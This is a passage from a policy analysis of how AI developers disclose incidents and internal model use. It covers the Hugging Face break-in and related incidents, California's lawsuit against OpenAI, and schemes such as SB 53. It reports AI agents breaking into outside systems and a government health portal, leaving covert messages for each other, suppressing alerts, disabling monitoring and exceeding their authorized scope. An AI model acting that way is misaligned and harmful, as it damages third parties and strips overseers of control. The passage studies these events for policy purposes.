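The fourth case involves the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to reports, OpenAI's models accessed the portal in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

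Much of the rest comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI and remains unproven. The state alleges that the models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a further allegation about foreign government databases containing sensitive health information but does not name the country.

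Between 10 and 40 days passed after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August it did. An emergency plan with a named contact could have shortened this delay. But the primer describes a plan held by a single agency, presumably in the developer's own country, and the affected government was on another continent. A plan should also include contacts abroad and specify whether the company or its own government calls them.

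### Would the primer's checks have come too late?

In this table, the days run from the event, or the earliest one, to the first known notice.

| Case | Stage | Days from event to notice | Who was told | Recommendations that could have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | Internal evaluation during limited internal use | At least 70 | The public, on 20 July | Safety framework, usage policy, oversight, information sharing |
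| Hugging Face | Testing, after warnings in training | 9 | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Containment under the safety framework, oversight, emergency plan |
| Three organizations | Testing in a partner's environment | 88 to 117 | The organizations and the partner on 27 July, the public on 30 July | Containment under the safety framework, oversight, emergency plan |
| Medicare portal | Training or testing, according to California's allegations | 72 to 101 | The Australian government, on 10 September | Containment under the safety framework, oversight, information sharing, emergency plan |

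A test before staff access would have come too late for the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, and it isn't clear that one would have prevented the other incidents. OpenAI's long-running model had gone through such tests. Some of the other models may already have been in use elsewhere when the incidents happened, but a rule about staff access doesn't govern how a company runs its hacking tests, either before or after staff get access.

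Meta had a similar incident. SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models got onto the internet after a setup error by Irregular, an outside firm that was testing it. An ITPro headline also names Irregular as the source of such errors in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers use the same testing firm, its mistakes can affect them all, so emergency plans should cover contractors too.

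These cases don't establish that testing is more dangerous than internal use. Hacking tests with the safeguards off are unusually likely to end in a break-in, which the victim may notice, while nobody outside the company would see a model quietly spoiling a safety experiment. There is also some evidence of trouble during ordinary internal use. California's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), cites an October report in which OpenAI said that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The primer's checks before internal use are aimed at this kind of agent.

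Apollo could also reply that the primer contains more than a decision about access. Stix and colleagues recommend separated networks, environments cut off from the internet, credentials that expire, complete logs, and software that detects unusual activity. All of these could have helped in July. The agents first built their message board with a login that OpenAI had given to many of them, so separate credentials would have made the board harder to set up. Separate credentials wouldn't have been enough, because the agents found another way to leave messages after OpenAI removed the shared login.

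The reply is right about the tools but not about their timing. In the primer, a company uses test results to decide which of these restrictions to apply, so most of them come after the tests. Stix and colleagues mention a secure environment for testing, but its purpose is to stop visiting experts from taking information away, and they don't discuss a model breaking out during a test. A company should instead contain and monitor a model from the start of training, and loosen the restrictions only when it has evidence that doing so is safe.

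Monitoring also needs a rule for what happens after an alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. More importantly, an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and responders let the test continue after OpenAI got an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

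The cases count against the primer's advice to tell the public very little. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had published, and might otherwise not have found three break-ins. An agency that received confidential reports could have warned other developers, but the primer doesn't give it that task. Incident reports should reach every company that runs similar tests, and publishing them is the simplest way to ensure that.

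### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. A company that wants to stop a model in an emergency therefore needs an up-to-date list of every copy and variant.

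OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on staff's use of coding agents. It is now extending the monitoring to training and tests, with the goal of covering every model that has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, and the most severe alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the people on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

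OpenAI is also writing a protocol for misbehaving models. It will set severity levels and clarify who may stop a model, who informs affected parties and who approves a restart. This covers much of what the primer recommends for an emergency plan, but OpenAI describes it as a company procedure and mentions no role for a government agency.

The consequences continued into the autumn. OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold in August, and ITPro later reported that the company would not release its next Astra model because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

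Anthropic accepted responsibility although the incidents began in a partner's environment, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organizational changes among the company's responses. The main weakness was that nobody had been reading the records, which Anthropic's wider monitoring of internal agents, announced at the end of August, addresses.

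Under the primer's proposal, an agency would investigate the causes of an incident, but neither company has handed that work to one. METR wants independent researchers to do it. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation was much narrower. OpenAI set its scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR therefore did not investigate the missed warnings in May, which matter most for designing an emergency plan.

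### California's lawsuit

Several state attorneys general responded to the break-in with a joint letter to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe.

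California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also alleges that OpenAI's training and testing are unsafe and a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

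The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office, and International Business Times UK points out that it does not represent 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been as minor as the post to GitHub. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July give this argument some support, but it is for the court to decide whether they made an attack on another company foreseeable.

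OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the misbehavior, and would continue to work with the attorney general's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point that the challenge isn't unique to OpenAI, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. But similar failures at other companies don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

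The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court could count very differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. In any case, the orders California wants would probably matter more than the penalties, because they would require OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. They would apply while a model was still in training or testing, when the primer's decision on internal deployment has no effect.

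The lawsuit could also make companies less willing to report incidents, since California is using a figure that OpenAI supplied. METR had a similar worry about its own investigation, and admits that it chose some of its wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. A government that wants to draw up emergency plans with developers should therefore decide beforehand how it may use their reports. It could promise not to penalize a company for reporting an incident promptly, while keeping the right to sue over the conduct that caused the incident.

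## How the recommendations compare with disclosure at release

Under the primer's recommendations, staff and a government agency learn about a model before anyone in the company starts using it. Under most other schemes, companies must publish information, or promise to, when a model becomes available outside the company. Three examples are the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, a proposal that Anthropic published in 2025, and the report that California's SB 53 requires when a developer deploys a new model.

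### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, with help from outsiders, and publish a report with every significant new public release. The report would describe the model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the results of safety tests, as far as the company could responsibly publish them. These promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

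Parts of the text also applied before release. The companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, including from their own employees, and to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. But a company could keep these promises without telling anyone that its staff had started using a particular model. Stix and colleagues mention the commitments only in passing, as one of several ways companies had begun to govern themselves.

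### Anthropic's proposal of 2025 and its revision

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework", much the same as a safety framework, and certify that they were following it. They would also have to publish a system card when they deployed a model, summarizing their tests, the results and the safeguards, and update the card after any substantial revision to the model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic wanted a law partly because companies could otherwise stop publishing these documents as their models became more powerful.

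The proposal doesn't mention internal use. The framework would have to address harm from "misaligned model autonomy", which can occur before release, so a careful company would include models that only its staff use. But a company could also take "deployment" to mean release and leave those models out.

Within a year, Anthropic's position had moved closer to the primer's recommendations. In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models a developer offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" ones it deploys internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. But the system card would still be due only when a model becomes available for general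 access.

### What SB 53 requires at release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The text in AGORA lists seven things that every frontier developer has to publish, none of which describes how dangerous the model is: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

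Developers above the act's $500 million revenue threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They can include these summaries in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Anthropic endorsed the act, which has much in common with its own proposal.

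The act defines deployment as giving a third party access to a model, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The report therefore becomes due when the first ordinary customer gets access, regardless of how many outside testers already have it. The confidential summaries for Cal OES are required whether or not the model is deployed.

| | White House commitments | Anthropic's 2025 proposal | SB 53's transparency report | The primer |
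|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers disclosure | A significant public release | Deployment | Making a new or substantially modified model available to a third party | The start of internal use |
| What the company discloses | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and test results | Tests, results and safeguards | Basic facts about the model and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | A system card and usage policy, with more detailed safety documents where national security is at stake |
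| To whom | The public | The public | The public | Staff with access and a government agency |
| Who can check it | Anyone able to use the model | Anyone able to use the model, and the authorities if the company lies about compliance | Anyone able to use the model, and the attorney general | The board, the agency and any outside experts they bring in |
| What happens if the company never releases the model | No report | No system card | No transparency report | The same disclosure as for any other internal model |

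The release-based schemes produce no report on a model that stays inside the company, and the primer's recommendations would give the public almost no information about any particular model. People would learn little from either approach alone about what a company is doing with its newest model.

### Claude Mythos Preview, from February to April 2026

The schemes can be compared on a real case because Anthropic has published the date its staff started using Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. It published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered the model to a few partners for cybersecurity work.

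The next table shows what each scheme would have guaranteed, whatever Anthropic actually told people. It assumes that the partners got access on 7 April and that Anthropic's summaries for California are due at the end of each calendar quarter, although the act allows other schedules.

| Date | Audience | White House commitments and Anthropic's 2025 proposal | SB 53 | The primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
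| 24 February, internal use begins | Staff | Nothing | Nothing | A system card and the usage policy |
| | Government | Nothing | Nothing | The same, with test results and a safety case if national security is at stake |
| | Public | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model |
| 31 March, the quarter ends | Staff | Nothing | Nothing | Any update the board has asked for |
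| | Government | Nothing | A confidential summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | Any update the board has sent |
| | Public | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model |
| 7 April, partners get access | Staff | The public report, if one is due | The transparency report | Nothing new |
| | Government | The public report, if one is due | The transparency report | Nothing new |
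| | Public | The public report, if one is due | The transparency report | Nothing about this model |

Under SB 53, California would have learned of the model's internal risks a week before the public did and 35 days after staff started using the model. Under the primer's recommendations, the agency would have learned of those risks before staff started using it. Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview, but Anthropic doesn't say when they received it, so they may have known about the model well before the end of March.

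Whether Anthropic had to disclose anything to the public on 7 April depends on what counts as a release. The White House commitments covered public releases, and it is hard to call access for a few selected partners a public release. Anthropic's 2025 proposal could be read either way. Even its newer framework would not have required a system card, because Mythos Preview was not generally available. Under that framework, Anthropic could have waited until its next risk report to cover the model. The most capable model in the February report was Claude Opus 4.6, and reports were due every six months, so the public might not have read about Mythos Preview until August.

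SB 53 gives the clearest answer, which is that the report was due when the first partner got access, because the partners are third parties and were using the model to secure software rather than mainly to evaluate it. If some had access before 7 April, as the critics of Anthropic's risk discussion claim, the report was due before that date. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company can give a partner access without anyone else noticing.

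Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages anyway, saying it thought it was important to document the model despite the lack of general access. The card also gives the date internal use began, which none of the three release-based schemes requires. Without that date, readers couldn't have worked out that staff had the model for six weeks before the public heard of it.

### What an earlier system card would have left out

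A system card written for Anthropic's staff on 24 February would have been much less informative than the one the company published in April. IST points out that the most concerning behavior emerged only in monitored internal use after the 24-hour review, and that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A February card could have reported the review, the tests completed by then and the company's worries, but not the incidents.

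The primer's timing is a weakness because Stix and colleagues want people to have the information before they use a model, when the company knows least about it. Staff who read a reassuring card on the first day may still believe it in the sixth week. The board can ask for updates, but a company should promise them in advance, for instance after two weeks of use and whenever monitoring finds a new kind of misbehavior. Everyone who received the first version should receive the updates.

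By contrast, the evaluations in the April card describe the final version of the model with safeguards in place, unless the card states otherwise. But staff had been working with earlier versions, some of which behaved worse. Anthropic described incidents involving those versions in the alignment section, but a company that reported only on its finished product would satisfy most readers and could leave out the weeks when its own systems were most at risk. SB 53 is also vague about earlier versions. It requires a summary of risk assessments "from the frontier model" that the company is deploying, and a lawyer could argue that an abandoned early version is a different model.

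### GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that nobody outside gets

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. None of the release-based schemes would have required OpenAI to publish a report on the model after shelving the release. OpenAI would still have sent summaries to California under SB 53 if it had assessed the risks of using the model internally.

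Whether the primer would have handled this case well depends on what OpenAI's staff were doing with the model, which is unclear from the reports about the shelving. If they were already using it for work, then under the primer's recommendations they and an agency should have had a system card beforehand. If they were only testing it, internal deployment had not begun, and the primer would not clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

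A company can therefore avoid both kinds of disclosure if a model does so badly in tests that the company neither releases it nor lets staff use it. Yet these are the results that other developers and an agency would most want to see, because a competitor may be training a similar model. To fix this, a company should also have to notify the agency when safety tests lead it to refuse or postpone a deployment, whether internal or external. The invented company did roughly this when it sent M's test results to the agency on 6 March, three days before the board made any decision.

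Disclosure at release is even harder to apply to a company that never releases a model. Under SB 53, a well-funded independent laboratory below the revenue threshold would not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries of internal-use risk, however capable its models were. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would have to publish a transparency report only if it gave a third party access to a model.

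Anthropic's proposals are better on this point because they use thresholds for either revenue or spending. A company that sells nothing can still build a frontier model, but it can hardly do so without spending a lot of money. In 2025 Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The 2026 version covers developers that train sufficiently large models and either have more than $500 million in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

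Regular risk reports would catch some of the models that never come out. Suppose a company uses a model internally for L weeks and then retires it, and that a report is due every T weeks and covers only the models in use at the time. If the timing is random and L is shorter than T, the chance that the model appears in a report is

L / T

If a model is in use for eight weeks and reports are due every 26 weeks, the chance that a report falls due during that use is 8/26, or about 31%. The framework would do better to require each report to cover every substantially riskier model that staff had used since the previous report.

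### Reasons to wait for release

When a company releases a model, customers can see that it is on sale and notice if its system card is missing. A company deploys a model internally by granting access to it on its own computers, and nobody outside can tell when that happens. An agency that receives no report therefore can't tell whether the company has no new model or has failed to report one.

Avoiding a duty that begins at release is also expensive, because the company has to give up selling the model. It might avoid a duty that begins with internal use just by calling the use "testing". This seems to me the best argument for release as a legal trigger, and it gets less attention than the argument about visibility. It doesn't apply to a company that would rather keep its model internal anyway.

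Once a model is released, people can compare the company's claims with the model itself. Kwon and Casper observe that public scrutiny often leads companies to make improvements when a problem becomes visible. They also note that customers want stable versions. A release card therefore describes a named, dated version, while an internal model may change every week.

Finally, a report at release reveals fewer secrets than one before release. Competitors can try the model themselves that day, so they learn little from a published test score that they couldn't find out on their own. Before release, even the model's existence is a secret, and METR concedes that keeping it secret gives some protection against theft.

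Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Only selected partners could use it, so most researchers had to trust the April card, much as an agency would have had to in February. Release allows independent checks only to the extent that the company gives independent people access.

### Reasons to tell people earlier

A report at release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, whereas an agency that gets the file beforehand can still ask for another test or help the company secure the weights. With Mythos Preview, the agency would have had 42 extra days to prepare for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems.

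METR also argues for telling the public about unreleased models. Its example is an image generator, without the usual restrictions, that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be suspicious of photographs, which makes it harder for anyone with access to the model to deceive them. More generally, METR argues that companies that impose risks on the public owe it an explanation of how they are reducing those risks.

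METR accepts that companies may delay announcing some capabilities, much as security researchers may wait before publishing a newly discovered software flaw. For models that are still secret, it wants companies to publish their policies on when to build larger models, how to disclose dangerous capabilities and how to reduce the risks of internal use. The primer would let the public see much of this, so its recommendations are closer to METR's than METR's language about the public's right to know suggests.

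The main weakness of early disclosure is that so few people receive it. If the agency is understaffed or wants to please the company, nobody else can object. A published system card may have thousands of readers, any of whom could notice a mistake.

### Continuous reporting on automated research

Both approaches attach disclosure to a particular model. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, are more interested in the work that models do. They wrote the report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and published it in August, a month after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called on the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. Two of its 23 recommendations concern transparency, and they cover five kinds of information:

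- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, including how internal systems perform on long or messy tasks;
- models' ability to do AI research, from debugging code to choosing experiments;
- how far each company has automated its research, including how often people review the work and how the company divides its computing power;
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
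- the documents that describe how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution.

The report generally favors publication and would reserve only particularly sensitive information for the government. But it opposes a law forcing companies to publish the first three kinds. It proposes that employees and industry bodies persuade them instead, and points out that companies used to be more open. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how performance grows with computing power and data. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress require transparency about risk management, incidents and behavior documents, and protect whistleblowers.

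OpenAI has already published some information of the third kind. By mid-August, according to OpenAI (2026), its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. These figures would be interesting even if OpenAI never released the models involved. But they measure consumption rather than results, and a researcher could use $7,000 worth of AI a day on failed experiments. OpenAI plans to keep publishing voluntarily, while protecting security and proprietary information, so it could stop reporting a measure that becomes embarrassing.

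Conflicting measurements show why outsiders need better data. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the methods and how much from the models each organization was able to test. CSET adds that the first transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated research, so a company can comply with all of them without answering this question.

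The proposal is weakest where it relies on companies' goodwill. A company that is far ahead has the most informative numbers and the strongest reasons to withhold them. The Institute for Progress replies that rivals in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. This is plausible for facts about the industry as a whole. For a company's own activities, the report instead argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. That may be right, but it is unlikely to persuade many chief executives.

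### New triggers and people on site

The Institute for Progress also discusses federal bills that would cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential reports on the risks of internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. These requirements resemble those in the state laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, has a more original trigger, requiring reports on an internal model with a demonstrated ability to substantially speed up or automate AI research.

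A trigger based on capability would cover a model that the company had neither released nor used. But the bill's wording needs attention, because it refers to a model that has shown this ability "when unprompted", and most automated research is done on request. A developer could argue that the definition excludes a model that did a month's research in a day on an engineer's instructions.

Someone still has to check whether a trigger has been met. The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place staff inside AI companies to follow major research projects and internal deployments. It proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the center and, in earlier work, a staff of 184. Officials on site would do much to solve the primer's problem that outsiders can't see the trigger, because they could see when employees got access. They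 would need the right to look at account records without asking first, and some protection against becoming too friendly with the people they watch.

### Combining the schemes

The easiest way to combine internal disclosure with disclosure at release is for the company to keep a single system card up to date. Staff and the agency would get the first version before internal use begins, then corrections as the company learned more. At release, the company would publish the latest version with redactions. This would add little paperwork, since SB 53 already accepts a system card as a transparency report and requires developers to keep the unredacted text. An official who had seen every version could check whether the company had removed unfavorable information before publication.

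The public version should also include a short history of internal use: the date it began, roughly how many people had access, which earlier versions they used, and any serious incidents. By then the model is on sale, so the history reveals little that would help a competitor. Anthropic gave the date and described several incidents for Mythos Preview, though no law required it to.

The schemes conflict over what the public should learn about models that are still secret. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish the capability gap between their internal and public models, while Stix and colleagues would keep it from the public for fear of a race.

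A compromise would be to publish the figures late, or to have an industry body combine several companies' figures so that nobody can identify the leader. Combined figures would show how fast the field is moving, which is what most policymakers need to know. They would be less useful for detecting a single company that had pulled far ahead, as in the primer's scenario about political power. The agency should therefore also receive each company's own figures.

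The conflict mostly ends when a company releases the model, but if it never does, secrecy could last indefinitely unless someone sets a date. One option is to require a public account six months after internal use begins, whether or not the company has released the model, with an extension only if the agency agrees that publication would endanger security. Six months is arbitrary and may be too long, because at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the model in the report might already have helped to build its replacement by then.
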